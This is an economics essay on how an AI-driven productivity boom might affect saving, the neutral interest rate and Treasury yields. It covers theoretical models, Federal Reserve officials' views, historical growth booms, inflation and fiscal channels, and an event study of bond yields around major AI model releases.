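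The figures without the race are a better guide, though they also assume 30% growth. They range from 5.7% to 7.2% for the 30-year real rate, while 30-year inflation-protected Treasuries yielded 3.31% on December 3. Either bond investors don't expect anything like 30% growth, or something such as the risk in Maresca's later model is holding the yield down, and we can't determine which from the yield alone.

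### Estimates for a more ordinary productivity boom

Most economists who advise central banks work with much slower growth than Maresca does. Lukasz Rachel of University College London estimates in *What next for r\*?* (2025) that AI could raise the neutral rate by perhaps one percentage point over five years. In his model of the supply of household saving and the demand for it in advanced economies, AI raises companies' demand for capital and lowers households' desired saving, and both changes push the neutral rate up. The direction of this effect depends on households expecting to share in the gains.

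In Rachel's baseline, without an AI boom, r* falls by half a percentage point by 2050 because people live longer and save more for retirement while productivity grows slowly. That is about two basis points a year, compared with 20 in the AI scenario. The AI effect is more than twice the fall in Caballero's example, whose figures are illustrative.

Other things besides AI could also raise r*. Rachel gets a similar one-point rise if recent losses on government bonds convince investors that the bonds are less safe than they thought. Government borrowing to pay for Social Security could add about half a point, and so could Asian and oil-exporting countries pulling back from Western assets. Several of these would have to happen together to bring r* back to its level before the 2008 financial crisis, and Rachel thinks that may not be very likely. If AI succeeds and yields rise by a point, it will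 be hard to know how much of the rise AI caused.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, uses a model in which AI can either raise or lower interest rates. Its *Progress and peril* (2026) presents four scenarios based on simulations by the economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul. The model has two kinds of household, capital owners and workers, and companies that judge whether further innovation and automation would be profitable.

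In the first scenario, business as usual, the economy grows by 2% a year and r* does not change. In the second, AI permanently raises growth by a fixed amount and r* rises. In the third, AI improves itself, growth keeps accelerating and r* also rises. Workers' share of income falls toward zero, so nearly all income goes to owners, but higher growth still outweighs any effect that shift has on saving.

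Of the BIS's scenarios, only the fourth, the "demand bottleneck," eventually lowers r*. Companies automate, and the workers they displace buy less. Other companies then see a shrinking market for new products and stop investing in innovation. Growth rises for a while and then drops below its old 2% trend, and r* likewise rises before falling below its pre-AI level. Fornaro and Wolf also get a lower natural rate from weak consumer spending, but in their model the economy keeps its higher productive capacity. In the BIS's scenario, low rates come with weak innovation and below-trend growth, which isn't what Slok means by success.

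The outcome depends on how much AI profits and innovation rely on consumer spending, how quickly competition cuts AI companies' margins, and how fast AI products and infrastructure become obsolete. The BIS considers all three uncertain today. The first is probably the hardest to measure, because weak consumer demand can take a long time to affect companies that sell AI mostly to other companies.

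The BIS's estimated effects are modest. Its *Annual Economic Report 2026* charts the natural rate in 2040 for all four scenarios on a scale from zero to 2%, and its growth chart stops at 5% in 2060. Even in the BIS's transformative AI scenario, growth is therefore much slower than in Maresca's models or in the work of Chow and colleagues.

These levels are low compared with current bond yields. Rachel puts r* for safe assets between 0% and 1.2%, so adding a percentage point for AI gives 1% to 2.2%. The 10-year real yield was 2.93% on December 3. The two aren't directly comparable, because the yield includes a term premium and reflects the Fed's rate increases to fight inflation. But AI could raise r* by as much as Rachel expects without pushing long-term yields above today's level, if investors have already priced in the increase.

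### What Federal Reserve officials expect

Two Fed officials argued in February 2026 that AI would probably raise the neutral rate. Vice Chair Philip Jefferson (2026), in *Economic Outlook and Supply-Side (Dis)Inflation Dynamics*, expected a lasting rise in productivity growth to increase the neutral rate "at least temporarily," because consumers would save less and companies would invest more. Barr (2026), in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, concluded that the AI boom "is unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy ..." Bloomberg Law reported in *Fed Officials Say AI Productivity Boost Could Raise Neutral Rate* (2026) that this view put them at odds with the Trump administration and its nominee to lead the Fed.

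Barr cites an estimate by Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief that AI could add 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. If consumption growth rises by the same amount, the saving equation implies that the real rate rises by 0.3 to 0.9 points with γ = 1, and by 0.6 to 1.8 points with γ = 2. Rachel's figure of one point is well within the combined range.

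Barr also says in a footnote that the economy may need AI just to keep productivity growing at its usual pace, because the gains from earlier inventions fade. Growth would then be higher than without AI but no higher than before, so r* would be unlikely to rise much above its old level.

Barr's argument that households will save less assumes that they expect higher wages. But one of Barr's scenarios is a "jobless boom," in which AI agents displace workers across professional and service occupations and layoffs soar. Workers who saw that coming would have good reason to save more. Barr mainly expects labor market disruption to be painful but fairly short, and the prediction of a higher r* fits that case much better than the jobless one.

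In July, Jefferson (2026), in *Navigating Economic Shocks*, still thought r* would likely rise if AI permanently raised productivity growth, but added that greater inequality could increase saving and push r* down. Greater income risk could also lead people to save more as a precaution. Jefferson described these as mitigating effects, which suggests a smaller rise more than a fall, and warned that the relationship between productivity growth and real rates has been noisy in the past.

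Neither official puts a number on AI's effect. Their views still matter to bondholders, because officials who believe r* has risen will see a given policy rate as less restrictive and be slower to cut it. If AI were in fact lowering r*, long-term yields might take some time to reflect it.

| Model | Who saves | Horizon | Effect on real rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maresca's 2026 model | Households that differ from one another | Growth reaches 11% | Safe rate falls to near zero; bond yields fall slightly |
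| Maresca's 2025 model | Identical households racing for wealth | Before AI arrives | One-year rate rises from about 3% to 10–16% |
| Chow and colleagues | Households in general, which save less | Long term | Large rise |
| Rachel | Households that expect higher incomes and save less | Five years | Up about 1 point |
| BIS, productivity boost or transformative AI | Capital owners and workers | 2040 | Up, to no more than about 2% |
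| BIS, demand bottleneck | Capital owners and workers, with spending too weak to sustain innovation | Long run | Up at first, then below the pre-AI level |

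## What past growth booms did to saving and real rates

Furman, Barr and Rachel all expect households to save less when they see higher incomes ahead. Americans saved less in the late 1990s, but saving rose in East Asia's fast-growing economies. It is less clear whether real rates rise with growth, because economists get different answers depending on which years they study and how they measure the real rate.

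### Growth came first, and saving followed

Countries that grow quickly tend to save a lot. In *Saving and Growth*, Carroll and Weil (1993) used data for 64 countries between 1958 and 1987, averaged over five-year periods, and found that faster growth in one period predicted higher saving in the next. If saving caused growth by funding investment, higher saving should also predict faster growth, but it did not, and any link in that direction was negative. The result was weaker for 22 mostly rich countries, and it lost statistical significance once Carroll and Weil allowed for shocks that hit every country at once.

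South Korea's economy grew by 6.1% a year between 1960 and 1974, while the country saved an average of 10.4% of its income. From 1975 to 1987, growth was a little slower, at 5.3%, but saving averaged 27.8%. Japan, Singapore and Hong Kong also grew fast first and saved heavily later.

The standard model has trouble producing high saving in fast-growing countries. Carroll and Weil simulated a country whose underlying growth rate rises from 2% to 3%. With γ = 1, saving drops immediately and stays below its old level for eight years. With γ = 4, it falls and stays down. Other economists have generated high saving by assuming that fast-growing countries start with very little capital, so people save to earn the huge return on it. But real interest rates in some of those simulations exceed 50%, while savers in many fast-growing countries earned surprisingly little. Carroll and Weil suspected that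 habit helped explain the high saving partly because people saved so much despite these low returns.

Carroll and Weil found a similar pattern among American families. In a sample of 287 households headed by people aged 30 to 40, one percentage point more predictable income growth was associated with additional wealth equal to almost 5% of a year's income. The association shrank when they controlled for income level. They predicted income growth mainly from education and occupation. People who stay in school longer may be more patient, in which case they would save more whatever they expected to earn.

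The cross-country result also depends on a few economies. In the full sample, an extra point of growth goes with about 1.1 points of extra saving, after allowing for how rich each country was at the start. Without Japan, Hong Kong and South Korea, the figure drops to 0.6 and is statistically indistinguishable from zero. So it matters a lot why East Asians saved so much.

### Why East Asia saved, and where China's money went

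China repeated the pattern on a much larger scale. Its economy grew about 10% a year in the 2000s, and national saving rose from under 40% of GDP to about half. China invested over 40% of its GDP and still had savings left over, much of which went into US Treasuries. Ben Bernanke, then a Fed governor, argued in 2005 that a "global saving glut" was holding down American interest rates. The economists Francis and Veronica Warnock estimated that purchases by foreign governments had lowered the 10-year yield by roughly 0.8 percentage points in the mid-2000s.

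China's boom is probably the best historical example of a growth boom that lowered Treasury yields, but fast growth was only one of the causes. Birth rates had fallen, so China had many workers, few children to support, and parents who could count on less help in old age. State companies had laid off tens of millions of people around the turn of the century and cut back the housing and health care they used to provide. Families who couldn't borrow much had to save before they could buy a home. China bought Treasuries largely because its central bank was buying dollars to hold down the yuan and needed somewhere to put them. Private savers might have bought shares or property instead.

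South Korea and Japan also had falling birth rates and limited consumer credit. Their governments held down the interest banks paid on deposits, so the low returns to savers there are poor evidence of what savers would have earned in a free market.

Most of these reasons to save are weaker in the United States, because households there can borrow easily and retired people receive Social Security. Gaps in the safety net are a partial exception. Many Americans get health insurance through their jobs, so an AI boom that threatened those jobs could give them a reason to save similar to that of Chinese workers.

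### Growth and real rates over the long run

Several economists have compared growth with real rates directly, without examining saving. Hamilton, Harris and colleagues (2015), in *The Equilibrium Real Funds Rate*, found a weak and unstable link. Lunsford and West (2018), in *Some Evidence on Secular Drivers of U.S. Safe Real Rates*, found that productivity growth and real rates tended to move in opposite directions. Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing (2022), in *Long-Run Trends in Long-Maturity Real Rates 1311-2022*, found the same for growth in total output. Chow and colleagues, whose theory predicts much higher rates from transformative AI, found a positive link.

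| Study | Sample | Measure of the real rate | Link with growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton and colleagues | US since 1869; rich countries since 1971 | Short-term rate minus a forecast based on past inflation | Weak; a few observations can change its sign |
| Lunsford and West | US, 1890–2016 | Short-term rate minus a forecast based on past inflation | Correlation with productivity growth of −0.55, or −0.23 since 1950 |
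| Rogoff and colleagues | Eight countries, 1318–2021 | Long-term government bond yield minus expected inflation | Correlation of −0.45 |
| Chow and colleagues | Up to 89 countries over about 30 years | 10-year inflation-linked yield, or ordinary yield minus surveyed inflation forecasts | Up about 0.6 points for each extra point of expected growth |

In American data, the correlation between growth and real rates changes sign when one or two business cycles are left out. Hamilton and colleagues found a correlation of −0.40 between average growth and the average real rate across seven cycles since the late 1950s, but it becomes +0.32 without the short cycle that ended in 1981. Across 29 cycles going back to the nineteenth century, the correlation is +0.23, or −0.23 without the two that ended in 1920 and 1948. They conclude that financial regulation, bubbles, inflation trends and slow recoveries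 have mattered more than growth. In 2017, Claudio Borio and colleagues at the BIS similarly found no reliable link between growth and short-term or long-term real rates in 19 countries since 1870. Lasting shifts in real rates lined up better with changes in monetary systems.

The negative correlation between productivity growth and real rates comes largely from wars and the fight against inflation, according to Lunsford's earlier study, the Cleveland Fed's *Productivity Growth and Real Interest Rates in the Long Run*. Productivity grew quickly around both world wars, while the government borrowed at rates well below inflation. In the 1980s productivity grew slowly, while the Fed under Paul Volcker held rates high to bring inflation down. These periods reveal little about how savers respond to growth. When Lunsford used only data from 1948 onward, the correlation over ten-year averages was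 close to zero.

The seven-century record is hard to interpret because default risk changed along with growth. Between 1318 and 1500, output grew by 0.14% a year and the real rate averaged 11.2%. Since 1914, growth has averaged 3.0% and the real rate 1.1%. Governments used to default more often, and lenders charged them for the risk. Chow and colleagues argue that part of the long decline reflects safer borrowers, and Rogoff and colleagues themselves list falling default risk as a possible cause. The correlation between growth and real rates is also imprecise. It uses only movements that last more than a century, so seven centuries provide about seven independent observations, and the 90% confidence interval runs from −0.85 to +0.10. The downward trend in real rates, about 17 basis points over the life of a 10-year note, is too slow to matter to most bondholders.

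Chow and colleagues come closer to testing the theory because they use expected growth, as the saving equation does, rather than recent growth. They compare professional forecasts of growth over the next ten years with real yields over the same period. They also avoid inferring expected inflation from past inflation, which can produce large errors. In September 2023, the simplest version of that method would have projected inflation of 3.7%, the rate over the previous year, when professional forecasters expected 2.7%. An error of that size moves the measured real rate by a full point. In their main estimate, expected growth would have to change by about 1.7 points to move the real rate that much.

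The evidence from Chow and colleagues has weaknesses too. Expected growth explains 21% to 27% of the variation in inflation-linked yields, but only 1% with ordinary bonds and more countries, where the effect also drops to about 0.2 points per point of growth. Populations were aging during these decades, which could have lowered both expected growth and real rates. Comparing five-year changes partly deals with this, and the link stays positive, but it explains at most a tenth of the variation. Chow and colleagues planned to use patent announcements to isolate the effect of growth news, but had not finished that test in the 2023 version, so their results are still correlations.

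Their measure is still the most relevant one for long Treasuries, and it suggests a positive but modest effect. Barr cites a range of AI productivity gains of 0.3 to 0.9 points a year. At 0.6 points of yield per point of growth, those gains would raise the 10-year real yield by about 0.2 to 0.5 points. That is less than Rachel's estimate of one point for r*, and about the same size as the 0.4-point fall in Caballero's example. If this range and Caballero's figure were both right, the two effects of an ordinary AI boom would roughly cancel. However, errors in measuring expected growth tend to shrink estimates like this one, so the true effect of growth may be larger.

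### The American boom of the late 1990s

The internet boom is the closest American precedent for AI investment. Productivity growth picked up from about 1.5% a year between 1973 and 1995 to more than 2.5% in the second half of the 1990s. As Furman would predict, business investment rose from about 12.5% of GDP in 1995 to 14.5% in 2000, and household saving fell from about 7% of after-tax income to about 5%.

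Jason Thomas, head of research at the investment firm Carlyle, uses this boom to argue that AI will not lower rates. Short-term real rates rose by about 300 basis points in the late 1990s, according to a Reuters column about his argument. Thomas says AI "is not something that falls out of the sky." Companies have to spend trillions of dollars to build it, and he argues that real rates have to rise so that households put off some spending and leave room for the investment.

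The table subtracts each year's consumer price inflation from the average Fed rate and the average 10-year yield.

| Year | Fed's rate minus inflation | 10-year yield minus inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 0.0% | 2.9% |
| 1994 | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| 1995 | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| 1996 | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| 1997 | 3.2% | 4.1% |
| 1998 | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| 1999 | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| 2000 | 2.9% | 2.7% |

These figures show a rise of 300 basis points only if you start in the early 1990s, when the Fed was holding its rate down after the 1990–91 recession. The real short rate had already reached 3% in 1995, before productivity sped up, and it was no higher in 2000. So most of Thomas's 300 basis points came from the recovery after that recession rather than from the internet.

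Thomas's conclusion is better supported than the number. The economy grew by more than 4% a year from 1996 to 2000 and inflation stayed moderate, even though the real short rate was around 3%, which suggests r* was high. It might have been higher if the federal budget had not moved from deficit to surplus, which added to national saving while households were saving less.

The choice of measure determines whether the late-1990s boom counts for or against a link between growth and long-term real rates. In the table, the real 10-year yield falls by 1.4 points between 1997 and 2000. But yields on inflation-protected bonds, which the Treasury began selling in January 1997, rose from about 3.4% on the first 10-year issue to about 4.3% on the one sold in January 2000. Oil prices pushed up inflation in 2000, and investors didn't expect that to last ten years, so subtracting it makes the real yield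 look too low. The inflation-protected bonds are the better guide, although they were hard to trade at first, which may have distorted their yields.

Anyone who bought long Treasuries in 1997 because they expected the internet to succeed had to hold them through that rise in real yields, which reversed only with the crash of 2000 to 2002. The economist Tyler Cowen expects a much longer wait with AI. He accepts that real rates tend to fall as societies get richer, but thinks AI will first raise them for several decades, until it has created enough wealth to replenish savings. AI that could do most human work might raise investment by 5% of US GDP or more. With the invented slopes used earlier, a 5% increase would add 2.5 percentage points to r*. Cowen calls his forecast more a guess than a prediction, but its order of events matches East Asia's, where the extra saving also came years after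 growth took off.

### When the gains go to owners

American workers' wages rose quickly during the 1990s boom, and labor's share of business output was higher in 2000 than in the middle of the decade. The fall in household saving is therefore good evidence of how people save during a boom when they expect higher pay, but poor evidence of what they would do if they expected to lose their jobs to software.

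China in the 2000s is closer to the case Caballero describes. Households' share of national income fell, companies kept more of their profits, and national saving rose sharply. But layoffs, an aging population and exchange-rate policy came at the same time, so nobody can say with confidence how much each contributed.

An older case is Britain's Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Robert Allen found that wages stagnated in the early nineteenth century while output per worker grew, and that the profit rate roughly doubled. Yet the yield on British government bonds fell from about 5% at the end of the Napoleonic Wars to a little over 3% in the 1840s. Peace explains much of that decline, but a technology that favored owners still raised the return on capital for decades without raising the government's borrowing costs. Maresca's 2026 model predicts this kind of gap between the two.

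Lunsford and West tested whether U.S. real rates are lower when the richest tenth of Americans receive a larger share of the country's income. The correlation has been −0.25 since 1950, which is the direction the saving argument predicts, but it is almost zero when measured from 1913. The top tenth's share is only a rough measure of the share that goes to capital, because top incomes also include high salaries.

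The strongest growth-related result in Lunsford and West's study is that real rates have tended to be high when total hours of work were growing quickly, with a correlation of 0.31 since 1890 and 0.81 since 1950. They think this partly reflects the age of the population. They also note that when people join the workforce or work longer hours, companies need more capital, but the number of savers doesn't change. AI that does human work would put similar upward pressure on rates, because it needs chips and power plants but doesn't add savers. Any extra saving would have to come from its owners.

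## Lower inflation and stronger public finances as other routes to lower yields

Long-term yields could fall in an AI boom even if saving did not rise. AI could slow inflation, so that lenders accept a smaller return in dollars, or it could increase tax revenue enough to make federal debt safer. Someone watching only the 10-year yield could easily mistake either effect for the result of higher saving.

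### Warsh's case for disinflation

In a newspaper article in late 2025, before he became Fed chair in May 2026, Kevin Warsh called AI a "significant disinflationary force," according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026). If companies can produce more with the same workers and equipment, the economy can grow faster without running short of either, and the Fed can keep rates lower. Slok's blunter argument rests on the same idea. Warsh adds that productivity statistics are backward-looking, so the Fed will cut rates too late if it waits for proof.

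Alan Greenspan set the precedent by holding off on raising rates during the boom of the late 1990s, as Bales (2026) points out in *The silent wager*, a paper for the German development bank KfW. That precedent isn't very encouraging for bondholders, because the Fed's rate minus inflation stayed near 3% for most of the boom, and Greenspan did raise rates in 1999.

Higher productivity has to work through several steps before it affects a 10-year yield. It lowers the cost of each unit, companies slow their price increases, the Fed sets a lower short-term rate, and investors expect that lower rate to last. Thiagarajan, Mocuta and Im (2026), in *From AI productivity to disinflation*, written for the financial company State Street, break down the first two steps. For a company whose main cost is labor,

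price growth ≈ markup growth + (wage growth − productivity growth) + growth in other costs

where the markup is the ratio of price to cost. Suppose wages grow by 4% a year, productivity grows by 2%, and nothing else changes. Prices then rise by 2%. If AI raises productivity growth to 3%, prices rise by only 1%. But they still rise by 2% if wage growth picks up to 5%, or if the company keeps the gain and lets its markup grow by 1% a year. Warsh has said that productivity gains come before wage gains, according to GlobeSt's *Trump's Fed Pick Faces Skepticism Over AI-Driven Growth* (2026). If wages do catch up, this source of disinflation is temporary.

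Competition largely determines how much of the gain companies keep. The only pharmacy in a small town can keep a cost saving that a coffee shop with a dozen nearby rivals would soon have to pass on to customers. Thiagarajan and colleagues cite an estimate that the average American markup rose from 21% above cost in 1980 to 61% in 2016, with the increase concentrated among companies that already charged the most. In the equation, that adds about 0.8 percentage points a year to price growth. Companies can also pass on the gain by improving software without raising the subscription price, but inflation statistics capture such improvements only partly. In an August speech, *In Our Time*, Warsh (2026) left open how much of the surplus would go to AI labs, chipmakers, energy producers and cloud providers, and how much to everyone else.

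Inflation fell between 1980 and 2016 even though markups rose, because the Fed brought it down. Over a decade or more, the Fed's target matters more for inflation than companies' costs do. Warsh calls the 2% target firm and fixed. If AI pushed inflation below 2%, a Fed committed to that target would cut rates until inflation came back up. The ordinary 10-year note already pays only 2.14 percentage points a year in compensation for inflation, so investors seem to expect the Fed to get close to its target. That compensation could fall much further only if investors believed the Fed would let inflation stay below target for years.

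So most of the effect would have to come from the Fed's rate over the next few years. Futures prices imply three quarter-point rises. If AI made those rises unnecessary, and the Fed's rate was therefore 0.75 percentage points lower for three years, the 10-year yield would fall by a little over 0.2 percentage points and the 30-year yield by less than 0.1.

### Why real yields could stay where they are

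Lower expected inflation would by itself reduce the yield on ordinary Treasuries but not on TIPS, which already protect buyers from inflation. Except in the few years when the Fed can cut rates early, real yields fall only if people want to save more, companies want to invest less, or investors accept a smaller premium.

The economist Nouriel Roubini, in a commentary published by NYU Stern, raises a further problem. If AI lowers inflation by making the economy grow faster, faster growth should also raise the equilibrium real rate. The saving equation used earlier gives a rough idea of the balance. An extra Δg of lasting growth raises the real rate by γΔg. If companies pass on a share p of the productivity gain as slower price growth, and the Fed lets inflation fall by that much,

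change in nominal yield = (γ − p)Δg

Thiagarajan and colleagues put γ between 1 and 2, and p is at most about 1, so the nominal yield doesn't fall. With half a point of extra growth, γ = 1.5 and p = 0.5, it rises by half a point. The historical evidence is more favorable to Warsh. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that real yields rise by only about 0.6 points for each point of expected growth. With 0.6 in place of γ, nominal yields fall if companies pass on more than 60% of the gain.

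A slump caused by job losses could lower both parts of the yield, because weak spending reduces inflation as well as the neutral rate. This is one of Thiagarajan and colleagues' three scenarios, but it is very different from what Warsh has in mind.

### Spending on AI comes before the savings

Janet Yellen, the former Treasury secretary and Fed chair, argues, much as Goolsbee does, that companies' investment and shareholders' spending raise demand before AI raises supply. Thiagarajan and colleagues cite an estimate that Americans spend 3.2 cents more a year for each extra dollar of stock market wealth. At that rate, a $10 trillion rise in share prices would add $320 billion to yearly spending, or about 1% of GDP. That is roughly three times what Fornaro and Wolf's assumption about capitalists implies. The true figure for AI shares is probably between these two estimates, because their owners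 are richer than the average shareholder.

Many of Warsh's colleagues agree with Yellen. Axios reported that Fed governor Lisa Cook pointed to about $1.5 trillion in announced data center plans and to rising prices for chips, software, construction labor, electricity and water. Alberto Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, argued in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality of Monetary Policy Today?* that the demand from AI is real, but the data on lasting productivity gains are inconclusive. American productivity has grown by about 2.4% a year over the past three years, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s, but the improvement began before most companies had adopted AI.

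In July, Warsh told senators that AI would probably raise measured prices over the following year, but that a one-time rise isn't necessarily inflationary because supply will respond, according to Axios' *Warsh* (2026). He is right that a single jump in prices needn't make them keep rising, but that distinction is hard to act on when inflation has been above target for more than five years. Levin (2026), in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, describes the argument as a long-run bet made while AI is adding to inflation. In November, after inflation had picked up again, many of Warsh's colleagues signaled support for more rate increases, according to Associated Press' *U.S. Fed chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (2026).

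Some evidence suggests that the demand side of this is overstated. Private investment has been roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates, investment, productivity, prices, and more*. The share going to data centers has risen, while the shares going to housing and, to a lesser extent, other construction have fallen. But high interest rates are part of why people are building fewer homes, so total investment may have stayed flat because rates had to be high to make room for AI.

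Expectations also affect whether inflation falls or rises first. In a 2024 model by Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues, which Thiagarajan and colleagues describe, AI lowers inflation at first if the productivity gains surprise people. If people expect the gains, they start spending early and inflation rises first. The second case looks closer to the United States today, after several years of headlines about AI.

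### Federal debt as a bet on growth

The other argument is that faster growth benefits investors in federal debt by improving the government's finances. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) make this argument in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. They suggest it as a reason Treasury yields have fallen around the release of new AI models, when the standard theory of saving predicts that they would rise.

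Tax revenue grows a little faster than the economy because rising incomes push people into higher tax brackets. Much of federal spending doesn't depend on growth. Medicare's cost depends mainly on how many people turn 65, Congress sets many other budgets each year, and retirees' Social Security checks rise with prices, not wages. Under the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) rules of thumb that Kung and colleagues use, if productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade, revenue falls by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion.

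They put the elasticity of revenue at 1.07, meaning that revenue rises by 1.07% when GDP rises by 1%. The elasticity of Social Security spending is 0.25 over ten years, rising to about 0.81 after thirty as new retirees claim benefits based on higher wages. The table applies the ten-year figures to a hypothetical budget. GDP starts at 100 and spending at 20, of which Social Security is 5. Half a percentage point of extra growth a year makes GDP 5% larger after a decade than it would otherwise have been.

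| | Without AI | With AI, spending barely responds | With AI, spending keeps up with GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 100 | 105 | 105 |
| Tax revenue | 18.0 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| Spending before interest | 20.0 | 20.1 | 21.0 |
| Deficit before interest, share of GDP | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from spending that does not change. Kung and colleagues give a revenue elasticity of 1.07 but also refer to a conflicting figure of 1.53, which Bales uses. With 1.53, the deficit in the middle column would be 0.6% of GDP.

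To estimate how better budgets affect bond prices, Kung and colleagues value the debt as a claim on all future primary surpluses (revenue minus spending other than interest). They discount these at Treasury yields plus a 2.6-point premium for the risk that GDP falls short of expectations. The primary deficits over the next thirty years have a present value of $12.5 trillion. The surpluses after that are worth $44.6 trillion, a figure they choose so that the total matches the debt's market value of about $32 trillion. An extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year reduces the thirty-year deficits to $11.2 trillion and leaves the value of the later surpluses about the same, so the debt is worth $1.3 trillion more.

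That is a gain of about 4%, and Kung and colleagues say yields would fall by about 70 basis points if investors fully priced it in (elsewhere they give 101 basis points for the same case). A 4% gain is consistent with a 70-basis-point fall if a one-point fall in yields raises the price of the average Treasury by a little under 6%. They already allow for higher real rates as growth picks up. With real rates held fixed, the gain would be $2.5 trillion, so the growth effect from the standard theory cancels about half of it.

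These estimates can't be right for larger productivity gains. An extra half point of growth adds $6.5 trillion, or 20% of the debt's value, which by the same arithmetic would lower yields by 3.5 percentage points. A full extra point raises the value by 108%. But cutting yields from 5% to zero would raise the price of the average Treasury by only about a third. A Treasury pays a fixed number of dollars, so once investors are confident of being repaid in money that holds its value, any further improvement in the budget benefits taxpayers rather than bondholders.

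This also weakens their claim that bondholders benefit from uncertainty about growth because they gain more from an extra point of growth than they lose from one point less. Lenders usually have more to lose from a bad outcome than to gain from a very good one.

A smaller effect is easier to believe. Bales assumes yields fall by 30 basis points for each 0.1 percentage points of extra growth, and calls even that the upper end of what is plausible. In Bales's simulation, an extra 0.4 percentage points of growth a year lowers federal debt in 2056 from 185% of GDP to 139% if interest rates are held constant, and to 113% if yields also fall. Yields may already reflect some of this benefit, because the CBO's projections include 0.1 percentage points of growth a year from AI.

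Kung and colleagues warn that Congress could return the money through tax cuts. In 2001 the CBO projected surpluses of $5.6 trillion, and the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 helped prevent them. Voters like tax cuts when the budget improves, but few politicians want to raise taxes when it gets worse. As the table shows, Congress could also use up nearly all the gain without changing taxes, by letting spending grow with the economy.

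The improvement in public finances also depends on who earns the money. John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of Yale expect AI to raise revenue but doubt that the tax system is set up to collect it well, especially from capital income, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). Suppose the government takes 30 cents of an extra dollar of wages and 20 cents of an extra dollar of profit. If 3% of GDP moves from wages to profits, the government loses revenue worth 0.3% of GDP a year, close to a third of the improvement in the table. This conflicts with the saving argument, which works best when the gains go to owners. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a Brookings working paper, adds that longer lives, support for displaced workers, higher interest costs and an AI arms race could also reduce the fiscal gains.

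### What each argument predicts for bond prices

Breakeven inflation is the gap between the yields on ordinary and inflation-protected bonds. Kung and colleagues attribute 39 basis points of their 101-point fall in yields to lower expected inflation, 44 to a lower term premium and 17 to a higher convenience yield. The convenience yield rises because a government that borrows less supplies fewer safe assets. Their term premium includes the fiscal risk premium described in the first section.

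| Argument | 10-year TIPS yield | Breakeven inflation | Term premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower inflation | Little changed; higher if growth speeds up for good | Falls | Little changed, or slightly lower if inflation becomes more predictable |
| Stronger public finances | Falls, unless faster growth raises expected real short rates by more | Falls | Falls |
| Higher saving | Falls | Little changed | Little changed |

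A fall in breakeven inflation with steady TIPS yields would therefore favor Warsh's argument. TIPS yields alone can't separate the fiscal argument from the saving one, because they would fall under either. In the saving argument, they fall because investors expect lower real short rates, while in the fiscal one they fall because investors demand a smaller premium to hold government debt, which should also make insurance against a US default cheaper. That premium could rise before it falls, since the government may borrow to subsidize chip factories and power plants years before any extra tax revenue comes in.

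## How bond yields moved around AI model releases

If bond investors come to expect more saving and lower rates in the 2030s, they can buy long Treasuries now, which lowers yields before saving changes. The release of a new AI model gives them news to react to on a known date. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that long-term Treasury yields fell around such dates, by more than ten basis points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. TIPS yields fell too. Under Furman's argument and the standard saving equation, yields should rise instead.

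Andrews and Farboodi at first studied only releases from 2023 and 2024. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 release dates, from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

### How they measured the change

The models come from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Andrews and Farboodi chose these companies because their models most consistently ranked near the top of Arena, a website where people compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. The list includes only major updates, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. Sixteen of the 30 release dates fall in 2025.

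The study focuses on bonds because a share price can rise for two reasons. Investors may expect higher profits, or they may put a higher value on money they will receive in the future. A Treasury pays the same amount whatever AI companies earn, so its price mostly reflects how investors value future money.

News about an AI model often gets out before its release. METR, which tests AI models, had access to GPT-4.5 a week early, for example. Andrews and Farboodi therefore start measuring yields well before each release. Their wider windows cover 30 trading days (about six weeks) on either side of the release, and their narrower ones cover 15. Yields typically start to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release.

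Windows this wide overlap. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro came out on consecutive days, less than a week after GPT-5.1. To deal with this, Andrews and Farboodi estimate

Δyₜ = Σ αⱼ + εₜ

where Δyₜ is the change in the yield on day t, and the sum includes one α for every release whose window covers that day. The subscript j counts trading days from the release, so α₅ is the typical change five days after one. The error εₜ covers everything else that moved yields. Adding up the αs from the start of a window to its end gives the typical total change. The method assumes that every release has the same effect and that overlapping effects add up. Andrews and Farboodi know this is imperfect but think it is better than ignoring the overlap.

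### Could it be chance?

Yields move every day for reasons unrelated to AI, and 30 dates is a small sample, so Andrews and Farboodi's main check compares the real release dates with placebo dates. They drew 5,000 random sets of trading days, matching the number of real releases in each calendar year, and repeated the calculation for each set. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the real one if releases had no effect. For the 10-year Treasury it is below 0.01 with the narrower windows and 0.04 with the wider ones.

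Placebo dates are a fair comparison only if companies release models more or less at random within a year. But one company may hurry out a model because a rival has just launched one. The second check allows for such clustering by keeping the real release dates and sliding the bond data up to 199 trading days earlier or later. It needs many months of data after each release, so Andrews and Farboodi had to drop releases after July 7, 2025. The evidence for the 10-year Treasury is weaker, with p-values of 0.04 and 0.19.

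Testing many maturities of two kinds of bond will produce some low p-values by chance, so the p-values in the table are corrected for multiple testing. The table also splits the releases by whether forecasters then expected general AI to arrive earlier or later.

| Releases | Placebo dates, 15 days | Placebo dates, 30 days | Shifted data, 15 days | Shifted data, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
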